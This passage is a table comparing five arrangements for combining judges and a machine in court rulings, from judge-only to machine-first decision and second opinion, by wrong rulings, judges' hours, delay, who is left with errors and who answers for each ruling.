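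The table uses the original inputs, with appeals only from the machine-first rulings. Where it gives two figures for the second opinion, the first assumes independent errors and the second assumes shared ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong rulings | Judges' hours | Delay | Who is most likely to be left with an error | Who answers for the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | 1,000 | 10,000 | Long if the court is short of judges | People whose judge missed something that another would have seen | The judge |
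| Triage, with the machine deciding easy cases | 800 | 4,000 | Almost none for easy cases, a queue for hard ones | People with unusual cases that look easy | The judge for hard cases, the court's administration for the rest |
| Draft-and-sign | 780 | About 3,300 | A shorter queue | People whose best evidence isn't in the draft | The judge who signed, even if she couldn't have found the mistake in the time she had |
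| Machine-first decision | 805 | 1,500 | Almost none at first, then a queue for appeals | People who don't appeal | The court's administration, and a judge only after an appeal |
| Second opinion | 280 or 600 | 11,800 or 11,000 | The longest queue | People whose case the judge and the machine misread in the same way | The first judge, or the fresh judge if there was a dispute |
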